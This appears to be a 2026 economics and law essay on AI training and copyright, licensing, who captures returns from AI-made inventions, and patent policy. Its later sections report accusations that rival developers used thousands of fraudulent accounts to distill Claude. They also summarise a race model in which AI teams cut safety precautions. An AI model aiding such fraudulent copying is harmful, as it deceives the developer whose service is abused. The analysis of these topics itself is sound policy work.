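The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the startup ROSS's copying of headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service, was not fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS's contractors copied 2,243 of them to train a search tool that ROSS hoped lawyers would use instead of Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court found market harm because ROSS was building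 a substitute. The tool only returned passages from existing opinions and generated no new text, so the decision may not extend to chatbots. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

The largest pending case combines lawsuits by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides want Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). Publishers say the case involves 10.8 million of their works. OpenAI quotes a US government brief in its support (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Harfield counted eight new AI copyright suits that month (*Top Noteworthy Copyright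 Stories from November 2026*, 2026).

### When free training helps and when it backfires

Yang and Zhang's model, which gave some support to partial copyright for AI works, also shows how free training could eventually hurt AI developers. In the model, a government sets the fee an AI company must pay for each work it trains on. Creators again choose whether to use AI, and the company decides how many human works to buy for its next model.

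If an AI company still has plenty of old works to train on, letting it train for free is best. A fee would only make it more expensive to improve the next model. Creators also earn more this way, because many of them use the AI and benefit when it gets better.

Letting the company train for free can backfire once it has used up the old works and can improve its model only with new ones. As the model gets better, more creators switch to using it and fewer produce the human works needed to improve it. The table applies Yang and Zhang's formulas to the values in their illustrations. The fee is a sixth of what a good work earns from its readers, and the company buys every good human work.

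| Quality of the AI model (from 0 to 1) | Creators working by hand, free training | Creators working by hand, with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 16% |

If an AI company can train on human works for free, a very good model leads people to stop making works by hand, which leaves nothing new to train the next model on. A fee keeps some people working by hand, so the next model can be better even though it costs more to train. But if the fee is too high, the company stops buying works and creators earn nothing from training. In Yang and Zhang's numerical examples, a moderate fee works best.

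Whether free training or a fee works better also depends on whether AI output gets copyright, because that protection draws more creators to AI. When old works are scarce, free training still does better if AI works get weak protection, but a fee does better if they get strong protection. The United States doesn't protect purely AI-made works, so free training is less risky there than it would be in a country that does.

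All of this depends on the assumption that only human works can improve a model. Yang and Zhang expect similar results as long as human works are more useful for training than AI works. That condition is plausible for news and fiction, but much less so for programs and proofs.

### Licenses for small collections and liability for large ones

Owners and AI developers could also agree on a price themselves. The economist Joshua Gans modelled this in 2024, and *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) summarizes his results. The model's key assumption is that some collections of works have too many owners for developers to negotiate with.

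A developer training a small model on an identifiable collection can buy a license first, and copyright then strengthens creators' incentives and makes society better off. But licensing everything beforehand isn't feasible for a developer training on much of the web, and copyright could then do more harm than good. For such cases, Gans proposes letting the developer train first and letting harmed owners claim compensation afterward.

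Suppose each license costs $200 to negotiate and each photograph is worth $1 to a developer. An agency that owns a million photographs can license them all in one deal. But if a million people each owned one photograph, the negotiations would cost $200 million for photographs worth $1 million.

Most of the deals Yang and Zhang list are of the first kind. OpenAI has licensed news from the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and has reportedly offered other publishers $1–5 million a year. Google made a deal with Reddit, which can license its users' posts in bulk.

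The two sides in the OpenAI case disagree about what such deals prove. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief that a robust market for training licenses already exists. Matthew Sag (2026), a law professor, replies in his amicus brief that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, and that companies sometimes pay only for access or to avoid a lawsuit. On Gans's reasoning, both could be right, because deals with a few large owners don't show that a developer could make deals with millions of small ones.

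Authors who lose readers to large numbers of AI books are the hardest to compensate after the fact. This can happen even if none of those books copied their work, and the AI would have been almost as good without any one author's work. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. Sag argues that it is speculative and collective, and that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address it. A small loss, such as $50, also isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover, even for an author with good evidence.

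### Works that an AI system could not do without

Liang and Lu propose that an AI's output should count as infringing a work if the AI could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. Courts now ask whether the output is substantially similar to the earlier work, but a model can imitate a novelist's style without copying any passage.

Let *C* be the collection and *g(C)* everything the AI can generate from it. An output infringes work *c* if it belongs to *g(C)* but not to *g(C without c)*. An output is permissible if the AI could still generate it no matter which single work is removed from *C*.

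In a simple version, each work is a point on a line and the AI can produce anything between two existing works. With works at 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10, it can produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 0 it could produce only outputs from 2 to 10, and without the work at 10 only those from 0 to 9. Outputs between 2 and 9 are permissible because the AI could produce them even if any one work were missing. Outputs in the other 30% of the range infringe one of the two outermost works.

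How often people create very unusual works determines whether infringement fades as the collection grows. Liang and Lu prove that the permissible share approaches 100% if such works are exponentially rare (a light-tailed distribution). If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some outputs may always depend on a single unusual work.

The share of outputs that depend on the most original work can vary greatly with how quickly original works become rare. Suppose a work's originality is its distance from zero. If works become rarer by the same factor with each added unit of distance, those outputs make up, on average, about 12% of the range with a thousand works and 7% with a million. If doubling the distance always halves the number of works at least that original, the average is 50% for a collection of any size.

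In the light-tailed case, another human work eventually adds almost nothing to what AI can make, so there is little reason to pay for it as training material. In the heavy-tailed case, a few unusual works remain valuable. Liang and Lu cite evidence that film revenue, citations and attention to artworks are heavy-tailed. But those figures measure how successful works are, not how unusual they are, and a hit film can be quite conventional.

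The test removes only one work at a time, so it misses cases where the AI needed either of two works. If a second artist also makes a work at 10, nothing above 9 infringes either one, although the AI needed at least one of them. Liang and Lu also assume that an AI gains nothing by building on its own output, and their model leaves out prices and decisions about how much to create. The model can identify the works an AI depends on, but not the payment that would lead people to make more of them.

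### Why strong rights may still pay too little

Dai and colleagues find that creators would be underpaid even if every owner could easily license their works. In their model, many creators sell to one AI developer, which sets the prices. The AI's answers improve as creators put in more effort. Some creators follow a common trend, so their works partly repeat one another.

Suppose an effort of *h* costs a creator *h*²/2, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the developer. Society does best at an effort of 1, where an extra unit costs as much as it is worth. But the developer must offer a price of *h* per unit to get an effort of *h*, so it pays *h*² in total and its profit is *h − h*². Its profit is highest at an effort of 0.5, half the level that is best for society.

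Dai and colleagues find that the most original creators, who ignore the trend, make about half the ideal effort. In a large market where everyone follows the trend equally, creators make 79% of the ideal effort. The value of extra effort in that market falls with the square of the effort already made, so the developer's losses grow quickly if effort is cut. Strong rights therefore fall furthest short of encouraging the ideal effort among creators whose work is hardest to replace.

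In a version of the model that runs over many years, a good AI also leads people to rely on it when they create. Their works become more alike, and the AI gets worse even though it keeps training on new human works. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision".

The underpayment depends on one buyer being dominant. Yang and Zhang instead assume that competition leaves the AI company with no profit. The market in 2026 is somewhere in between, with several large developers that could each license the same book. Dai and colleagues also leave out what creators earn from readers, so nobody in their model makes any effort when training is free. That is hard to reconcile with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors kept up their output of books written without AI.

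### Collective payment and how to divide it

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate with the AI developer on behalf of all creators. Music organizations such as ASCAP and BMI already license many songwriters' work together, mainly to reduce negotiation. The proposed intermediary would also counter the developer's power to set prices.

In the example above, it could arrange a payment of 1 per unit of effort, minus a fixed 0.25. The creator would then put in the ideal effort of 1, receive 0.75 and have 0.25 left after costs, twice as much as before. The developer would still make 0.25. In the full proposal, the most original creators would be paid according to what they contribute, which would remove the penalty on originality.

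To do this, the intermediary has to know what each creator contributes. Dai and colleagues assume that it does, and they present the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. An intermediary that controlled most human works might also charge too much. As with patents, a joint price can be higher than separate ones when the works can substitute for one another.

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) measure contributions by comparing how likely the AI is to produce a given output when trained on different combinations of owners' works. Each owner's share depends on how much its works raise that likelihood, averaged over the combinations. Two owners who supply identical works split the credit equally, which fixes the gap in Liang and Lu's test. In experiments with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, the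 method gave the largest share to the artist whose style the output most resembled.

Computing these shares exactly requires training a model on each combination of owners' works. There are 16 combinations for four owners and more than a million for 20. Approximations require less computation, but Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners. They also warn that an owner could add AI-made images to claim a larger share.

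A flat payment for each work would be much simpler, but it would encourage that kind of padding. If every new e-book on Amazon earned the $3,000 that Anthropic is paying for each pirated book, the 300,000 or more released each month would cost AI developers at least $900 million a month. Much of that money would go to AI-written books that add little to what the models already know.

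## Who captures the returns from AI-made inventions and works

Part of the value of an AI-made product goes to payments for training material. The rest is split among the AI developer, the person who directs the AI, the firm that develops the product and its buyers. The split depends mostly on who controls an input that the others need and can't get elsewhere. Whoever does can demand most of the profit, and everyone else gets roughly what they could have earned doing something else.

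Exclusive rights create scarcity only at some points in this chain. A patent makes the finished product scarce. Copyright makes training material scarce only if AI developers need permission to use it and can't find a substitute. The rule that inventors must be human means a company needs a person to name as inventor, but such people aren't scarce if it can name almost any employee who worked on the project.

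### Dividing the value of one invention

Suppose AI has cut the total cost of the water filter to $380,000. Running the AI costs $80,000, an engineer who directs it and checks its designs costs $100,000, and development costs $200,000. The filter stays useful for 40 years and could be worth $18 million to the public over that time. The AI learned about valves from technical manuals. Several firms could manufacture the filter equally well, and without a patent, rivals would need two years to copy it.

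The table shows what each party gains after its costs, ignoring interest.

| | One AI developer, 20-year patent | Competing AI developers, 20-year patent | Competing AI developers, no patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers of the manuals | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI developer | $4.62 million | $0 | $0 |
| Engineer, beyond normal pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm that develops the filter | $0 | $4.62 million | $0.12 million |
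| Buyers | $11 million | $11 million | $17.3 million |
| Deadweight loss | $2 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |

If there is only one AI developer, the manufacturers bid against each other for the design until the developer has the whole profit. If several developers compete, the price of using AI falls to the cost of providing it. The manufacturer that patents the filter first then keeps the profit, unless it spent most of that profit racing the others to the patent. Buyers get $11 million either way, because as long as the filter gets made, market power in AI changes who receives the monopoly profit but not how much buyers pay.

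For each year cut from the patent term, whoever collects the monopoly profit loses $250,000 and buyers gain $350,000. The length of the term doesn't affect the engineer, the publishers or an AI developer with strong competitors, because none of them receives a share of that profit.

Any of them could get a share by becoming hard to replace. If one valve maker had the only records of how valves wear out, and the AI couldn't design the filter without those records, the valve maker could demand part of the $4.62 million. Copyright wouldn't protect the measurements in the records, but the valve maker could keep them secret.

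### How much innovators used to keep

The patent owner's $4.62 million is about 26% of what the filter could be worth to the public. Before AI, when the filter cost $2 million, the owner would have kept $3 million, or 17%.

Most innovators keep only a small share of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations to society since 1948, counting only profits above a normal return on investment. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction.

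The 2.2% reflects a small initial share that competition soon wore away. Innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, and that share then shrank by about 20% a year. In a simplified version of the calculation, the gain to society lasts forever and the innovator's part of it, in today's money, is

*share = initial share × r / (r + yearly erosion)*

Here *r* is the discount rate after allowing for economic growth. A rate of 9% gives 2.2%.

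AI could raise or lower that figure. If easier copying made the innovator's share shrink by 40% a year, innovators would keep 1.3% of the gain. If a few companies with the best models could capture 20% of the gain at first, and that share shrank no faster than before, they would keep 6.2%. Cheaper invention also raises the figure wherever a patent keeps prices up, because the money saved becomes profit, as it did for the filter. AI will therefore probably lower the share for products that rivals can copy quickly and raise it for products with long, effective patents.

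Nordhaus's estimate is an average for the whole economy and includes many improvements that nobody patented, so it is a poor guide to the share that drug companies keep. It also can't show whether innovators earned enough, because the data leave out innovations that companies never attempted.

### What the contracts give customers

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, don't claim ownership of what their systems produce, although a developer could. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers own the outputs, and Anthropic may not train its models on them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give individual users ownership of their output, and the May 2025 version of its business agreement does the same for companies.

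Owning an output is worth much less than owning a patent. Both companies give the customer their rights, "if any", in the output. If no person conceived the filter, there may be no patent right to transfer, leaving the customer with only a description of a filter that anyone may make. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output. The contract doesn't stop others from using the invention, so the customer still needs a patent or secrecy to keep it exclusive.

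Customers also bear some of the legal risk. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that Claude's output violates someone's intellectual property, but it excludes claims that arise from using a patented invention contained in the output. If a customer uses a valve design from Claude that another company has already patented, the customer has to deal with any lawsuit.

OpenAI's terms are somewhat worse for individuals than for businesses. Unless individuals opt out, OpenAI may use what they type and the answers they receive to improve its models, so an amateur inventor may supply training material unpaid. The terms also forbid users to present output as human-made when it wasn't. Someone who hides AI's role from a patent office could be breaking a contract as well as putting the patent at risk.

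The same contracts also protect the developers from competition. OpenAI bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own, although its business agreement allows some exceptions. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service", including competing AI models. These bans make a model's abilities scarcer without a patent. Unlike a patent, which binds everyone, they bind only those who agreed to the contract.

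Anthropic's ban may become more important as the company expands into other industries. The clause doesn't define "competing", and Anthropic now has its own drug discovery projects, so a small biotech company might reasonably ask whether its drug would count as a competing product. Anthropic presumably doesn't read the clause that broadly, since it works with several drug companies, and a large customer could negotiate clearer wording.

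### Taking a share of discoveries

OpenAI has considered charging some customers according to what they discover. Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that AI's move into drug discovery and other research would bring new ways to charge: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." Efrati reported the idea as a plan in *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries*.

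The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI then played down the idea. He wrote that large organizations had shown interest in such partnerships but that OpenAI wasn't doing this "today". Any future deal would be a special agreement with a particular company and wouldn't affect individual users.

This kind of pricing makes good economic sense. A dominant developer that charged everyone a flat $1 million would lose every project worth less than that. If it took a percentage instead, small projects could go ahead and large ones would pay more. A startup with no money could also use the AI and pay only if its invention succeeded.

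The percentage has to leave the customer enough to develop the product. The drug in the earlier example earns 500 against costs of 410, so a 20% share of sales would leave the company with 400, and it would drop the project. A 20% share of the profit would cost it only 18. The software earns 19 against costs of 1.9, so it would be profitable under either arrangement. A standard percentage of sales would therefore do the most harm to the products that most need a long patent.

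Sharing sales revenue would also give AI developers a new reason to favor longer patents. A developer that takes a share of sales earns more when a patent lasts longer, while one that charges for usage earns about the same from a customer's invention whether the patent lasts two years or 20, at least until customers cut back on research.

Some AI developers are also moving into drug development. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought the startup Coefficient Bio in April, for a reported $400 million in stock, and Mithril Medicine, a rare-disease company with one employee, in July. In October, Anthropic announced its own drug discovery efforts and early results from six partners. The investor Edward Kliphuis expects a leading AI developer to buy a whole drug company in 2027.

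OpenAI made a different kind of purchase in October when it bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate their development programs. OpenAI noted that a new medicine takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval.

These purchases make sense if AI is making promising molecules plentiful. The people and organizations that can turn a molecule into an approved drug are then the scarce input, and an AI developer that sells only a model has little bargaining power. A developer that also makes the drug can own the patent and keep the whole profit.

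### Whether competition keeps AI cheap

Prices in 2026 look more like the table's competitive columns than its single-developer one, at least for models below the very top. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares models by their score on a set of tests and their average cost per task. Muse Ember scores 36 and costs $0.14 a task, about a fiftieth of the $6.95 for Muse Wonder, which scores 44.

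That comparison is weak evidence about competition, because Meta makes both models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 is a better test. It gets the same score as Muse Ember but costs $0.41 a task, almost three times as much. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) advertises this cost advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies charge the same basic rates for the text their small models read and write, so Muse Ember's advantage probably comes from using less text per task.

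More capable models also face competition. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed models from six companies that scored between 59 and 61 on an earlier version of its tests.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | $0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | $0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $1.23 |

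A customer whose invention needs only a model of this quality can choose from at least six suppliers, so none of them can demand much of the profit. But some customers pay more than twice the lowest price for a model with the same score, perhaps because they trust a particular model or have built their software around it.

A cheap model provides no such protection if only the strongest model can find the invention. An AI developer may not sell access to that model, as with the internal version of Claude that proved VP ≠ VNP. A company with a similar lead in chemistry could patent the results itself. A rival might catch up within a few months, but a patent filed before then could protect the company's product for up to 20 years.

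Suppliers of computing power may also take a large share. Friar calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and reports that from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts while its yearly revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in every year. If computing power limits how much AI a company can sell, chip makers and power plant owners can charge more, and AI developers may keep less than their revenue suggests. The figures don't prove that computing power limits sales, because OpenAI may have bought more of it as demand grew.

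### Who ends up owning the patents

Suppose ten companies each get a tenth of the patents in a field. If AI makes one of them ten times as productive and the others don't adopt it, that company's share rises to 53%. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warned about this kind of concentration.

A concentrated AI industry wouldn't necessarily lead to concentrated patent ownership. If thousands of companies use the same model and each owns the output it generates, as under current contracts, the patents could have thousands of owners. Ownership would become concentrated if AI developers kept their best models to themselves, or if only a few customers had the laboratories and private data needed to use those models.

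### Human inventors, artists and importing countries

Most human inventors sign their patents over to an employer, so a longer patent term helps them only if the employer has to share the profit to keep them. AI makes such sharing less likely for an engineer whose work many others could do with the same model.

A few people with rare skills are in a much stronger position. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a startup with no name or product. That valuation is a bet on future profits rather than income, but it suggests that investors considered someone who could direct AI drug research much scarcer than the AI itself.

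The same rule applies to artists, although they depend less on employers. Novelists with loyal readers are therefore in a stronger position than sellers of stock pictures. Copyright protects both groups from copying, but not from competition with new works.

The returns go to the countries where the owners of the patents and the AI companies are based. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, reports that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk will use Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers. If Anthropic's standard terms applied, Novo would own what Claude produced and keep any patent profits, while Anthropic, an American company, would collect fees for the AI. If Anthropic instead received a share of the discoveries, more of the money would go to the United States, which already receives far more in foreign royalties than it pays.

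Countries that own few patents or AI companies gain mainly as buyers. Suppose one has 2% of the filter's customers and none of its owners. If it alone cut its patents from 20 years to two, its buyers would gain $126,000 over the 18 years without a patent. The filter's owner would lose $90,000 out of $5 million, far too little to stop the project. Every importing country has the same incentive, but if they all did this, nobody would develop the filter. The main trade agreement on intellectual property requires its members to offer patent terms of at least 20 years.

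### Whether shorter terms would spread the gains

Shorter terms would spread the gains more widely. Each year removed from a term moves money from one owner to thousands of buyers, who together gain more than the owner loses. New companies can also build on the invention sooner, as small companies did in the study of court decisions described earlier.

But shorter terms can also favor large companies. Suppose a startup with no factory would have to spend $180,000 to find the filter. A manufacturer would then spend $200,000 on development, and a two-year patent would earn $500,000. That leaves $300,000 to divide between them. An even split would give the startup $150,000, less than it would spend, so it wouldn't begin the search. A large manufacturer that used the same AI wouldn't have to share the $500,000, and would make a profit of $120,000 after spending $380,000 on the search and development.

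With a three-year patent, the startup would get $275,000 and more than recover its costs. Specialists that sell inventions to other companies have to share the profit, so a patent term that only just repays a company that does everything itself will drive them out. One extra year is enough in this example, so the argument supports patents lasting somewhat longer than the break-even term, but not a return to 20 years.

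Shorter terms also help buyers less when a company has advantages besides the patent. The filter's price falls to $10 after the patent expires only if several companies can sell it. If one company controls the stores, or buyers trust only one brand, the price may stay near $60 and that company will keep collecting most of the $250,000 a year. A shorter patent would then move the profit from the inventor to the owner of the next scarcest input, in this case the stores or the brand, and leave buyers no better off.

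Customers usually benefit a lot when the patent on a drug taken as a pill expires, because generic manufacturers can make the same compound and pharmacies can substitute it. They often benefit much less when a patent expires on software that depends on private data or a large network of users. Letting customers take their data to a competitor might help them more than shortening the software patent.

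## How exclusive rights affect the building and control of advanced AI

Patent rules may influence how companies build AI systems. If AI developers count on profits from what their models invent, patents help pay for those models. Patents also increase the reward for getting ahead of other developers, which can make a company less careful.

### Whether models need patents on what they invent

Training a model is expensive, but each invention it then makes costs little. In their 2023 paper on AI-generated inventions, de Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest treating the model and everything it invents as one "mega invention". They ask whether a patent on the model alone would give companies enough reason to build it, or whether its inventions need patents too. They find this hard to answer because the answer depends on how much the model costs and how much its inventions can earn without patents.

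De Rassenfosse and colleagues reject the comparison between a model's inventions and the screws made by a patented machine. A factory can charge for every screw, but anyone who sees an unprotected invention can copy it. Under the comparison, patents on a model's inventions may seem to reward the same work twice, because someone who patents a screw-making machine doesn't get another patent on each screw.

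The water filter's numbers give an idea of how long patents on a model's inventions would have to last. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and each of its inventions costs $200,000 to develop and earns $250,000 a year under patent. The break-even term is then

*(training cost that inventions must repay ÷ number of inventions + development cost) ÷ yearly profit*

| Inventions from the model | Term needed if inventions repay all the training | Term needed if other customers pay for 90% of it |
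|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

A general-purpose model earns revenue from many customers who never invent anything, so income from its inventions has to cover only a small part of the training cost. A model that only designs proteins has no such customers, and if it leads to just a few products, those products may need long patents to recover the cost of training it.

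Patents on every invention also reward the owners of the most productive models most. De Rassenfosse and colleagues consider this an advantage at first sight, but they expect each model to reach a point where its further inventions are almost worthless and patents on them do little except enlarge the owner's portfolio. They cite Choi and Gerlach, who show that when one company has a larger patent portfolio, its rival has less incentive to develop a new product.

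### How AI developers paid for their models in 2026

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers were paying the company at least $1 million a year, and that many customers pay based on usage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion.

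Few companies that specialize in AI rely much on patents. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, while DeepSeek and xAI filed none related to AI. Samsung filed 682 and Google 671. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, counts 35 OpenAI filings worldwide by late 2025. They mostly cover product features such as text editing, not the basic design of its models. The 18-month delay before publication means these counts may miss recent filings, but it can't explain a gap as wide as the one between OpenAI and Google.

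These companies can therefore raise money for large models without holding many patents. It is harder to tell whether they could still do so if their customers couldn't patent what the models invent. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter at 11%, so with the same costs, the company could have lost about a ninth of its revenue before making an operating loss on that measure. Customers looking for patentable inventions may have provided less than that, and many would have kept paying something even if they couldn't get patents.

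A single quarter doesn't settle the matter, though. Fried reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $637 billion on computing, which it can afford only if its revenue keeps growing. Some of its investors may be counting on a share of future drugs and materials. Weaker patents on those products would probably lead to smaller models or slower growth, not an end to training.

A post on Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argues that AI needs stronger patents. It objects to a Supreme Court test that excludes abstract ideas and leaves it uncertain which AI methods qualify. It also cites forecasts that AI will greatly increase economic growth, which are a reason to want more AI but not evidence that patents would produce it. The post makes a better point about licensing, which lets inventors profit from an idea without manufacturing anything. Without a patent, a small laboratory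 that can't afford a data center would struggle to sell a better training method to a company with its own data center.

### Copying a model by learning from its answers

AI developers rely on secrecy and on staying ahead, but distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one, makes both less effective. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can distill them too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI developers, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

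Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), conclude in a September advisory about Chinese AI companies that such copying makes developing a leading model significantly faster and cheaper. Both accusations come from interested parties. But Anthropic also told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried notes that some outside experts attribute much of that revenue to distillation.

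Suppose a model costs $10 billion and earns $1 billion a month until a competitor matches it. If matching it takes 18 months of independent research, the developer can recover its costs through secrecy alone. If a competitor can match it in six months through distillation, the developer recovers only $6 billion and will probably spend less on its next model.

The law gives an AI developer little protection against a customer who uses its model's answers to train a competing model. A customer who pays for an answer hasn't stolen a secret by reading it, and the United States gives no copyright to purely AI-written text. Terms of service forbid this use but are hard to enforce against a company abroad. A patent would bind companies that never agreed to any terms, but only if they used the patented method in a country where the patent applied. AI developers are in much the same position as the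 writers whose books they trained on, since the work of both is used to improve products that compete with them.

*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls on Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and on the government to sanction the Chinese companies involved in distillation. The executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation as of October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (Reuters, 2026) points out that distillation could also undermine US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

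If AI models become easier to copy, patents on inventions could matter more to their developers. A developer whose competitors can use its model's answers to copy the model may keep its best model private and sell only what the model invents. Even if competitors copy the model later, they can't legally use inventions the developer has already patented.

Some developers give up secrecy by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, packed a year's worth of policy debate into "a single news cycle".

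Publishing the weights lets other companies sell access to the model for little more than the cost of running it. The developer then has to recover its training costs another way, such as by selling related services. A company that patents an invention made with the free model keeps the whole profit, although it paid nothing toward the training. Outside researchers can examine the model for safety problems, but the developer can no longer refuse dangerous requests or close a user's account, and nobody can recall the copies.

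### How a larger prize can reduce care

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

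A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a competitor's does, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It can also represent the size of the prize, because it is how much more a team gets from winning than from a competitor winning.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* on average, so the team gains *εse/μ*. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

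*s = μ / (en)*

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. The table applies their formulas to five teams with *μ* set to 1. The percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates of any real risk.

| Advantage of winning over losing (*e*) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own skill | If every team knows everyone's skill |
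|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

A smaller prize makes the race safer whatever the teams know. The race is more dangerous when teams have some knowledge than when they have none, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. The danger also falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. If *μ* is 5 and the teams know nothing, all five take full precautions even when *e* is 1.

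Patents on AI-made inventions are only part of the prize. If *e* is 0.5 and these patents account for a fifth of it, halving their value with a shorter term lowers *e* to 0.45. Among five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, this reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to about 56%.

Most of the other gains from leading in AI have no fixed expiry date. A developer's know-how keeps its value until competitors catch up, and a leading model can help build the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A shorter patent term would not weaken that incentive to hurry.

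Shorter terms would reduce the reward for leading in AI most where a brief lead turns into a long monopoly in another industry, as in the earlier example of a company ahead in chemistry. A five-year term would make that lead worth much less. But if the company discovered drugs that needed ten years of trials, nobody would develop them under a five-year patent, so the public would go without those medicines in exchange for a slightly safer race.

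The model is also relevant to Hansen's argument that stopping distillation would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. When every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its skill lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at full safety. Protection from copying could make the leader more careful by lengthening that lead, but it could also make the leader less careful by increasing the prize.

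When no team knows anyone's skill, safety depends on the prize multiplied by the number of teams. A ban on distillation that doubled the prize and halved the number of teams would leave safety unchanged, but one that doubled the prize and removed only one team in five would make the race more dangerous.

The model leaves out some reasons for a company to be careful. Customers may avoid a developer with a bad safety record, and courts can make it pay for harm. The model also has only one winner, while in 2026 several developers sold AI systems of similar quality. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share technology, merge their projects or agree on common aims. Any of these would reduce the difference between winning and losing more directly than a shorter patent.

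### When publication helps and when it does harm

Publishing a patent application shows competitors and outside safety researchers how an invention works, while keeping it a trade secret hides it from both. But more patents from AI developers might not help safety researchers much. Applicants have to explain how to make and use what they claim, but they don't have to report failed safety tests or describe a model's training data. Patents on product features, like most of OpenAI's, reveal even less about how a model behaves.

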